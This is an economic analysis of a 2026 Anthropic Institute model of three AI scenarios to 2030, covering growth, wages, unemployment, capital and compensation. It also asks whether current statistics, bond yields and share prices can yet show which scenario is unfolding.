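The 15.4 percent growth that would nearly win MacAskill's bet comes from a model that Korinek and Jones built with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. The Anthropic Institute published the model with a web tool that lets readers rerun it with their own numbers. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) without assigning probabilities to them. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that McCrory sees the scenarios as an aid to planning, because people still have some influence over which future they get.

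### The inputs

The model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62 percent of employment. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. The model assumes that AI can affect only cognitive workers' tasks before 2030. Seven inputs define each scenario.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
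|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | Assumed; the mid-2026 value of 14 percent comes from data on Claude use |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | Assumed; the mid-2026 value of 10 percent is a judgment from business surveys |
| Gain per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Assumed; trials and leading firms suggest 0.30 to 0.45 today |
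| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent | Assumed; 50 percent resembles chat use today |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Assumed; 0.5 matches 1987–2017 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 estimated from past job changes, the rest assumed |
| Share of their staff shortfall that growing occupations advertise each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | Assumed |

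A gain of 0.30 means 35 percent more output for the same cost. A gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means more than twice as much. Anthropic's own estimate from conversations with Claude is far higher, at 1.6, or about five times as much output, and even the extreme scenario falls short of it.

The values for automation also have some basis in present use. In about half of conversations in Claude's chat product, people hand a task over to the model. The share is about three-quarters when firms connect Claude directly to their own software. The extreme scenario's 90 percent describes a world where most people delegate to agents. That scenario also assumes no new human tasks, which is much harsher than the historical record. New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 and were about half as numerous over the next thirty years.

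The job-search input measures how effectively people search for work outside their own group. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between the two groups, which implies an effectiveness of 0.17. Managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office staff, and fitting the input to them alone would give about 0.09. Korinek and colleagues set it even lower in the extreme scenario because millions of people would be looking for jobs that other employers had not yet created.

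No data available today could confirm the 2030 values. The speed of advertising new jobs is the only input that makes the extreme scenario gentler than the others. Every other input makes it more productive or harder on cognitive workers, so the scenario combines very capable AI with an unusually bad labour market, though either could occur without the other.

### Three numbers explain the productivity gap

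Acemoglu's task formula already gives almost the same productivity results as the full model. Written with these inputs, it is

TFP gain ≈ labour share × reach × diffusion × gain

| Scenario | Multiplication | Formula | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.7 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Substantial | 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 3.2 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Extreme | 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 14.4 percent | 13.4 percent |

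The formula's result is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, the product of a reach 2.5 times as large, diffusion 3 times as large and a gain about 2.7 times as large. The full model lowers the extreme result by a percentage point because people spend a smaller share of their money on tasks that AI has made cheap. The productivity gap between the scenarios therefore depends mostly on the assumptions about reach, diffusion and gain.

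This also makes intermediate cases easy to work out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume. Combining the extreme scenario's reach and gain with the modest scenario's diffusion gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 4.8 percent. That is much closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one, so even someone with Clark's short timeline could expect moderate effects by 2030.

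The formula doesn't include the share of work that AI does alone. A contract review that costs half as much saves the same money whether AI replaced the lawyer or helped her. Automation matters for GDP and for who receives the gain, because it creates demand for machines instead of people.

### Output, pay and jobs

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
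| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | – | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
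| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

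The modest scenario amounts to ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial one, labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its usual range. In the extreme one, unemployment is higher than the annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis, which was just under 10 percent.

The simulation runs in monthly steps. As AI spreads, firms need fewer cognitive workers, because a task that becomes 10 percent cheaper attracts only about 5 percent more demand. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. The rest of the economy is richer, which raises demand for builders, drivers and cooks, and their employers advertise more jobs. Displaced cognitive workers apply for these jobs at a disadvantage.

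Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web version of the scenarios, tracks these moves in the substantial scenario. By 2030, 2.5 percent of all workers have been displaced from cognitive work. Most of them (1.8 percent of all workers) have moved to another occupation, and the other 0.7 percent still need to. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, cognitive employment falls by about 13 percent of the labour force and unemployment rises by 8 percentage points, so unemployment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the lost cognitive jobs.

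Cognitive workers lose mainly because changing occupation is slow. If everyone could switch immediately and at no cost, then even with the extreme scenario's technology, the model would give a single wage about 7 percent above the no-AI path and GDP more than 40 percent above it.

The line between the two groups is crude, though. The web version suggests that displaced coders might become nurses, but nurses count as cognitive workers in the model, as do doctors and schoolteachers. Their pay therefore falls by 11.5 percent in the extreme scenario, even though AI can't wash a patient or supervise a playground. In a real economy, displaced workers might find more openings in other cognitive jobs than the model allows, which would make the losses smaller and less evenly spread.

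### How much depends on new machines

In the extreme scenario, investment adds more to GDP than TFP does. Measured in log points, so that the parts roughly add up, extra capital contributes about 21 and TFP about 13, while higher unemployment subtracts about 5.

Investment also affects how workers and owners of capital share the gain. To a first approximation,

0.6 × (rise in the average wage) + 0.4 × (rise in the rental price of capital) = TFP gain

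The rental price is what a firm pays to use machines, buildings and computers for a year. In the substantial scenario, if that price did not change, the whole TFP gain would go to workers and wages would rise by about 5.5 percent. But firms compete for scarce machines and push the rental price up by 4.6 percent, so wages rise by only about 2 percent.

How far the rental price of capital rises depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in that price. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and also tried other values. These are their results for the extreme scenario.

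| Elasticity of capital supply | Extra capital | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 percent | +21.3 percent | −9.2 percent | 41.2 percent |
| 3 (main case) | 56.3 percent | +32.4 percent | +9.7 percent | 45.2 percent |
| 6 | 67.1 percent | +37.2 percent | +18.3 percent | 46.9 percent |
| No limit | 82.2 percent | +43.3 percent | +30.1 percent | 49.1 percent |

At an elasticity of 1, the average wage falls below the no-AI path in the substantial scenario too, by 1.6 percent. So whether AI raises or lowers average pay by 2030 depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an AI boom.

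The main value, 3, looks high for such a short period. It is half the long-run estimate of about 6 by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, whose model economy needs decades to adjust. Korinek and colleagues say that five years of saving at historical rates would give a lower value, but they chose 3 because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and install within a year or two.

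Capital in the model is worth 3.5 times annual GDP, or about $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. By a rough calculation, raising it by 56 percent would take $66 trillion of extra capital in three and a half years, or about $19 trillion a year, while annual GDP grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion. Even at an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would be worth $39 trillion. Falling chip prices would help, because each dollar would buy more computing, and foreigners could supply part of the money. But the extreme GDP figure still seems too high for the AI it assumes. The TFP gain of 13.4 percent is more credible, since it doesn't require the investment boom.

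The model also has no households deciding how much to save. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so they demand a higher return. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including saving decisions could raise the return on capital substantially. With the preferences in Korinek and Suh's earlier model, people who expected their consumption to keep growing by 15 percent a year would want a return of about 34 percent (0.04 + 2 × 0.15), compared with 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. This comparison overstates the problem if people expect the boom to be short, but it suggests that finding enough savers would be difficult.

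### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive work falls, either pay or employment must fall too. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay for cognitive work closes half of the gap to its market-clearing level each year. The table shows the results of the extreme scenario at other speeds of adjustment.

| Time to close half the gap | Cognitive wage | Other wages | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
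|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2 percent | +70.1 percent | 2.6 percent | +36.6 percent |
| 1 year (main case) | −11.5 percent | +33.6 percent | 17.9 percent | +32.4 percent |
| 2.4 years | −2.9 percent | +25.8 percent | 21.7 percent | +30.5 percent |
| 7 years | +2.8 percent | +21.1 percent | 24.0 percent | +29.2 percent |

With fully flexible pay, almost all cognitive workers keep their jobs, but other occupations pay nearly three times as much as theirs. Almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work if pay is very rigid, while those who keep their jobs lose no pay. The headline figure of 17.9 percent unemployment therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of pay rigidity, which determines how the same loss is divided between lower pay and unemployment.

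The evidence on how fast pay adjusts is mixed. Employers rarely cut the wages of people they keep, which favours the slowest adjustment. But pay for new hires is flexible, and displaced workers who find another job typically earn 10 to 20 percent less. Korinek and colleagues chose one year because employers are more willing to cut pay after a large and visible shock, as many did in 2009 and 2020. That is reasonable, but those shocks were mostly temporary, and workers may resist a permanent cut for longer.

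### What compensation would cost

In the extreme scenario, total labour income barely changes, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI. Their wages would have made up about 37 percent of GDP (0.624 × 60 percent), so the loss equals 11.6 percent of what GDP would have been. Because the economy is a third larger than it would have been, the same sum is about 9 percent of GDP in the scenario, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

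A yearly transfer that large would restore cognitive workers' income, and everyone else together would still gain the full increase in GDP. The money could come from owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent above the no-AI path, or from other workers, whose total pay has risen by nearly as much as cognitive workers have lost. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers of this size have no precedent as a response to technological change, and that most people who lost work to Chinese imports received no such compensation.

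Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic. Tabarrok, an economist who runs the Marginal Revolution blog with Cowen, gives three reasons:

- **Retirement and entry.** An accountant who retires doesn't have to retrain, and a young person can choose nursing instead of accounting. This moves labour between occupations without making anyone unemployed.
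- **Taxes.** When labour receives 45 percent of income, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption lowers workers' net burden by about 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would therefore give workers 2.75 percent of GDP.
- **Precedents.** American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition came to about 5 percent, in a single settlement.

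These reasons are stronger for a slow transition than for the extreme scenario. Tabarrok accepts that retirement and entry would do little by 2030. The tax change would help all workers, including those whose pay had just risen by a third. If the relief were proportional to earnings, cognitive workers would get about 43 percent of it, or 1.2 percent of GDP, compared with the 9 percent of GDP they had lost. Both precedents were smaller than 9 percent of GDP and ended soon, while this transfer would have to last as long as the losses.

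Tabarrok also ran the model's code for ten years rather than to 2030, and found that workers as a whole would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario. In the other two, growth is large enough to make up for labour's smaller share. But the ten-year run still assumes that robots never compete for jobs outside cognitive work, which is much less plausible for 2036 than for 2030.

Growth doesn't always make it easy to compensate workers who lose income, either. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues take reach, diffusion and gain from the substantial scenario, and automation and slow re-employment from the extreme one. They also assume no new tasks and a capital supply elasticity of 1. GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, and total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with little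 more than a third in the extreme scenario. Compensation could be politically harder in this case, because little of the gain would be left for the people paying for it.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their own inputs, through a survey run by the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They then answered questions about use, automation, time saved and finding a new job.

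| Input | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 44 percent | 20–59 percent |
| Diffusion | 40 percent | 22–61 percent |
| Share automated | 47 percent | 25–65 percent |
| Gain, in logarithms | 0.44 | 0.09–1.02 |
| Job-search effectiveness | 0.064 | 0.025–0.111 |

Running the model on each person's answers gives a median 2030 GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path (10 percent in the web version), with median growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These medians are very close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the GDP results ranges from 3 to 19 percent above the no-AI path.

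Nobody asked the respondents about growth, so 5.3 percent is not a growth rate that Americans said they expect. The GDP results come from only 3,259 people, because about half the sample answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and many of the others skipped a question or weren't sure.

The figure for reach is especially doubtful. Each of the eight tasks counts equally, so writing emails adds as much to AI's reach as winning a Nobel Prize. Expecting AI to do all eight translates to a reach of 95 percent of cognitive work, and the median respondent's expectation of six translates to 71 percent. But cognitive workers in the survey gave a median answer of 27 percent when asked how much of their own working time AI could cover by 2030. Using that number would cut reach from 44 to about 17 percent of all tasks, lower than in even the modest scenario. People often expect a new technology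 to affect other people's work more than their own, and it isn't obvious which answer is nearer the truth.

### What the model leaves out

Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor, David Romer and Moll, commented on a draft. Because of their comments, the model now lets the return on capital rise and wages in the two groups diverge. Anthropic also published the criticisms it had not yet resolved, without saying who made them.

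Some reviewers doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink. In the model, these jobs must shrink because demand for a task always grows by less than its cost falls. If cheaper legal advice led people to buy far more of it, however, law firms might hire more people. Such hiring is less likely where AI does the whole task alone, as it mostly does in the extreme scenario.

Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, since its research effect is small. GATE, the Epoch AI model in which extra output pays for more automation, indeed produces faster growth than the extreme scenario once AI does about the same share of tasks. Moll and Imas draw the opposite lesson from the Anthropic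 Institute's numbers, pointing out that even its model reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme scenario.

Nolan objects that GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can produce, not on whether anyone can afford to buy it. The model can't produce a spiral of layoffs and falling spending, or a financial crisis in which investors who had paid for too many data centres stopped lending. Total labour income in the extreme scenario is no lower than without AI, which limits the danger somewhat, but the losses fall on households that may have large mortgages and little time to adjust. The model also omits the demand created by building data centres. The extreme scenario requires so much investment that the economy might well overheat before demand fell short.

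The modelled costs to individuals are probably too low. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same, and a displaced manager who becomes an electrician gets an electrician's full pay on the first day. In reality, people who change occupation often start on entry-level pay, and some never recover their old income.

The model's starting labour share, a conventional 60 percent, is open to question. Brown reports that workers' share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though the two figures may use different definitions of labour income. Using 53 percent would lower the formula's TFP gain in the extreme scenario from 14.4 to 12.7 percent, a small change compared with the uncertainty about diffusion.

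The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out robotics, which is defensible over three years but not over ten. Good robots would raise output by doing physical work that now limits it. They would also compete for the jobs that displaced cognitive workers are expected to move into, so the 34 percent pay rise in those occupations could shrink or disappear.

The extreme result also depends heavily on the end date. GDP grows 15.4 percent in the final year, so it must have been only about 16 percent above the no-AI path at the start of 2029, with half of the gain arriving in the last twelve months. If the same developments came a year later, the extreme scenario would show a gain of about 16 percent in 2030 instead of 32 percent. That delay would lower GDP more than any of the changes to capital supply or wages that Korinek and colleagues tested.

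## Can current data and market prices tell the scenarios apart?

Current data and market prices mostly can't tell the scenarios apart yet. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. By the task formula, TFP at the start of 2027 is only about half a percent higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. That is roughly six months of ordinary growth, and TFP growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

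The small effects visible so far could therefore mean either that AI will matter little or that the economy is in the first year of a much larger change. Firms that are reorganising around AI can also look less productive for a while (the productivity J-curve), which makes the figures even harder to interpret.

### Investment, prices and productivity

The clearest effects so far come from building AI rather than using it. In a Federal Reserve staff paper covering evidence mostly up to June 2026, Carollo and colleagues find a sharp rise in spending on data centres and the chips inside them. Memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive, and so has software, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. These price increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. AI should eventually lower prices by making production cheaper, so the economy seems to be paying for AI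 before it sees much of the benefit.

They find small and mixed effects on jobs in their review, including some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition lies ahead. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI.

Researchers disagree about whether AI's gains are showing up in productivity data. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to the official data, which he took as a sign that the gains were starting to appear. Comparing industries would help to settle this, because AI should raise productivity most where people use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve, finds that productivity seems to grow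 faster in information, finance and business services than in construction or hospitality. But these trends have been fairly steady over time, so the gap gives little sign of a recent boost from AI.

Light use is probably part of the reason. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at typical American firms, who said AI had raised productivity and that they expected larger gains. The measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones and came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from lower costs, the only source of gains the task formula includes.

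### The latest official figures

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate that Axios reported in November, well above the modest scenario's 2.4 percent for 2029. But this is a single quarter, in which output rose by about 1 percent, and the upward revision came from consumer spending and from business investment fuelled by the AI boom.

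Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anybody later uses it productively. Statisticians subtract imports, which limits the effect. If a company orders $100 billion of servers and $70 billion of them come from abroad, GDP rises by only $30 billion. Soto and colleagues estimate that imports of computers and parts offset much of the investment in the quarters when those imports jumped. The remaining boost to GDP would also appear in a modest scenario, and it would disappear if the building stopped.

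Output per hour is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. This slow growth weakens Imas's reading from March. The modest scenario implies about the same rate for 2029, but growth would look much the same at this stage under the extreme scenario.

Labour's share of income is the most striking of the three figures. The International Business Times reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. All the scenarios predict a falling share, so the decline looks at first like AI replacing workers.

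Workers' share of gross domestic income can fall even if AI has replaced nobody. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, and computing equipment loses its value quickly. If data centres add $100 billion to depreciation, workers' share falls. High profits at chipmakers have the same effect. The share's current level also isn't comparable with the 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' model, partly because it counts only pay and benefits, which leave out the earnings of the self-employed. Only changes in the share from here on can help to separate the scenarios.

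### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI does the simple tasks that firms give to beginners, young people should be affected first. Three recent studies looked for this effect and reached different conclusions, but they also measured different things.

- **United States.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared employment. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement.
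- **France.** The Banque de France compared hiring for permanent jobs. Since late 2022 it has fallen more for young people in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount shows no discernible fall.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The French results are less contradictory than they look, because a firm can hire fewer young people without shrinking if fewer workers leave. For example, a firm with 100 employees that normally hires ten people and loses ten each year could instead hire six and lose six. Soto and colleagues also cite early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs.

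The Canadian result is a more serious challenge. If hiring fell in jobs that are barely exposed to AI, something else must have reduced it, and that could also explain part of the fall in exposed jobs. This doesn't rule out an effect in the United States, where the study found a gap between young people in exposed jobs and their peers. The American study is decent evidence that AI has hurt one group of entry-level workers, though exposed jobs may also have declined for other reasons, such as technology firms cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic.

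Even if an effect of this size is real, it is weak evidence about which scenario is unfolding. If the group made up 2 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall in its employment would be about 0.4 percent of total employment. Firms might make no further cuts, or they might be starting with the easiest ones and make more later.

### The interest-rate test

Market prices have an advantage over official statistics because they depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to forecast transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, while those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. Both expectations make lenders scarcer, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

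The standard equation is

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1 percent chance each year adds about 1 point. A very high rate would therefore be a sign of transformative AI, but not of whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe.

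The interest rate depends heavily on γ. Estimates of γ range from about 0.5 to 5, which implies an interest rate between 8.5 and 76 percent when growth is 15 percent.

Investors are also unsure whether a boom will come. Suppose consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year until 2030, then either continues at that rate or jumps to 15 percent. The table shows the yield (the yearly return if held to maturity) on a ten-year inflation-linked bond bought at the end of 2026, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

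| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Certain | 12 percent |

The yield rises slowly at first as a boom becomes more likely, because a bond pays the same whether or not the boom happens, and investors value the money most if it doesn't. A 10 percent chance of an enormous boom adds only 0.6 percentage points to the yield, which ordinary economic news could easily hide. The test therefore works much better when investors think a boom is likely than when they consider it only a serious possibility.

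Economists dispute even the basic link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues find it in the prices of inflation-linked bonds and in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. Menzie Chinn cites one of them in *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (Econbrowser, 2026). Inflation-linked bonds are the better measure, but the American data begin only in 1999, so by 2022 they covered little more than two non-overlapping ten-year periods.

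### What yields have done in 2026

In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

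Real rates are no longer low. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) uses Federal Reserve data and puts the ten-year real yield at 2.90 percent on 4 December, up from 1.85 percent a year earlier and compared with a median of 1.08 percent since 2003. Expected inflation fell slightly over the year, so the rise in the nominal ten-year yield, to 5.01 percent, came entirely from the real yield.

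In the example above, a rise of 1.05 points would mean that investors had gone from ruling out the boom to giving it a 16 percent chance. It would be a mistake to take that number literally. The yield of a year ago was well below the 2.5 percent that the equation gives for no boom at all, so the equation clearly misses other things that move yields by a point or so. There are also at least four explanations for the rise:

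- **Faster growth.** By one measure, expectations of stronger growth were the main cause, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*. Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes a similar argument.
- **Borrowing to build AI.** Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. In August, though, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that weaker housing investment was offsetting the pressure from data centres for the time being.
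- **Government deficits.** Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, thinks lenders want more compensation because public debt is growing out of control.
- **The Federal Reserve.** A New York Fed model attributes about 0.54 points of the rise to higher expected short-term rates, and 0.36 to the extra return that investors want for tying up their money. Three models that the economist Tom Lawler compared, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), also give expected short-term rates the larger role.

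The models don't show whether investors expect an AI boom. Investors would expect higher short-term rates if they foresaw one, but also if they thought the Federal Reserve would have to fight inflation, which was 3.7 percent in the year to September.

Brooks treats the fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. If AI borrowing had been pushing yields up, they should have dropped when investors began to doubt the building boom, but they barely moved. Over the next ten days the real yield rose from 2.63 to 2.92 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). This counts somewhat against the borrowing explanation, but the shares fell in the week of the midterm elections, which may also have affected yields by changing investors' expectations about deficits.

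Borrowing is the explanation for higher real rates that is most likely to mislead anyone using the test. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres can raise real rates even if the data centres never produce a boom. Because rates have recently risen, the old argument that low rates prove investors expect no boom no longer applies, but the rise is weak evidence that they expect explosive growth.

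### Bond yields around AI releases

A more precise approach is to look at how yields move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise around these dates.

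They fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The falls came mainly around releases that had moved the date earlier. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

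With γ at 2, the equation implies that the average fall reflects a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual consumption growth. Alternatively, investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that nobody would care about a bond payment. Good news about AI progress could plausibly make investors less afraid of extinction, but it would be odd for it to make them expect slower growth.

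Caleb Maresca of New York University proposes a solution to the puzzle. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Most of the gains go to households that own risky assets, such as shares. Households that rely on wages expect to lose, so they save more and buy safe bonds. Yields then depend on how bond buyers fare, and much less on average consumption. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting transformative AI could raise rates well before it arrived, so whether rates rise or fall depends on the details of the model.

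Yields may also fall because wealthy people who gain from AI save much of the money, or because AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. The kind of model also seems to matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

The size of the falls is also hard to explain. If every fall were permanent, 30 of them would add up to about 3 percentage points, more than the ten-year real yield at the end of 2025. Either much of the effect fades after six weeks or something else pushed yields up by almost as much. Andrews and Farboodi make a good case that bond investors react to AI news, but their study doesn't support the simple rule that faster AI progress means higher rates.

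Chow and colleagues had already listed some exceptions to their rule. Great uncertainty about the future can lower rates, because people save as a precaution. Rates may also stay the same if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI brings so many new products that extra money remains as valuable as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth can take different forms. The extreme scenario creates another exception because it requires enormous investment. While the economy is building machines, consumption grows more slowly than GDP, and the equation includes consumption, not GDP.

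### Share prices and recession forecasts

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Rapid growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest case, where profits grow in line with the economy and risk plays no role, a share is worth

next year's profit / (r − g)

If γ is 1, r − g equals ρ, so faster growth doesn't change the ratio of share prices to profits, but if γ is 2, faster growth lowers it. Fear of extinction also lowers this ratio. High prices for AI companies mainly show that investors expect those companies to do well, perhaps at the expense of other companies.

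The autumn's losses are just as ambiguous. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, and chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. On the same day, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The losses and the finding are compatible, since AI could improve very quickly and still earn less than investors had expected. A shortage of money would still matter, because the extreme scenario depends on a rapid expansion of capital.

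The companies' own spending is another clue to expectations. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, combined this spending with industry forecasts and concluded that it implies high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty. But executives may also be spending heavily for fear of falling behind rivals, even if they don't expect a boom in the wider economy.

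Most macroeconomists expect neither a boom nor a crash soon. In the December FT-Booth survey, which Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) summarises, they forecast continued growth, and the most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of a recession, which is understandable because large technology companies currently plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026.

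The survey can't separate the scenarios, because steady growth over the next year fits all of them. Even a collapse in AI spending wouldn't prove the modest scenario right, because investors in the dot-com boom lost a great deal of money on a technology that later spread widely. But a collapse would make the extreme scenario very unlikely by 2030, since there would be too few machines.

### Observations that would separate the scenarios

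The table gives the values that Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply for six observations. The first two rows apply the task formula to the model's assumed paths for reach, diffusion and gains. Growth in output per hour is GDP growth minus employment growth.

| Observation | Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | Start of 2028 | 2 percent | 4 percent | 7 percent |
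| TFP growth | During 2027 | 1.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Growth in output per hour | During 2029 | About 2 percent | About 5 percent | Over 15 percent |
| Pay in other occupations relative to cognitive ones, compared with no AI | Start of 2030 | +0.7 percent | +6 percent | +51 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | Start of 2030 | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
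| Labour's share of income, compared with no AI | Start of 2030 | −0.6 points | −3.9 points | −14.8 points |

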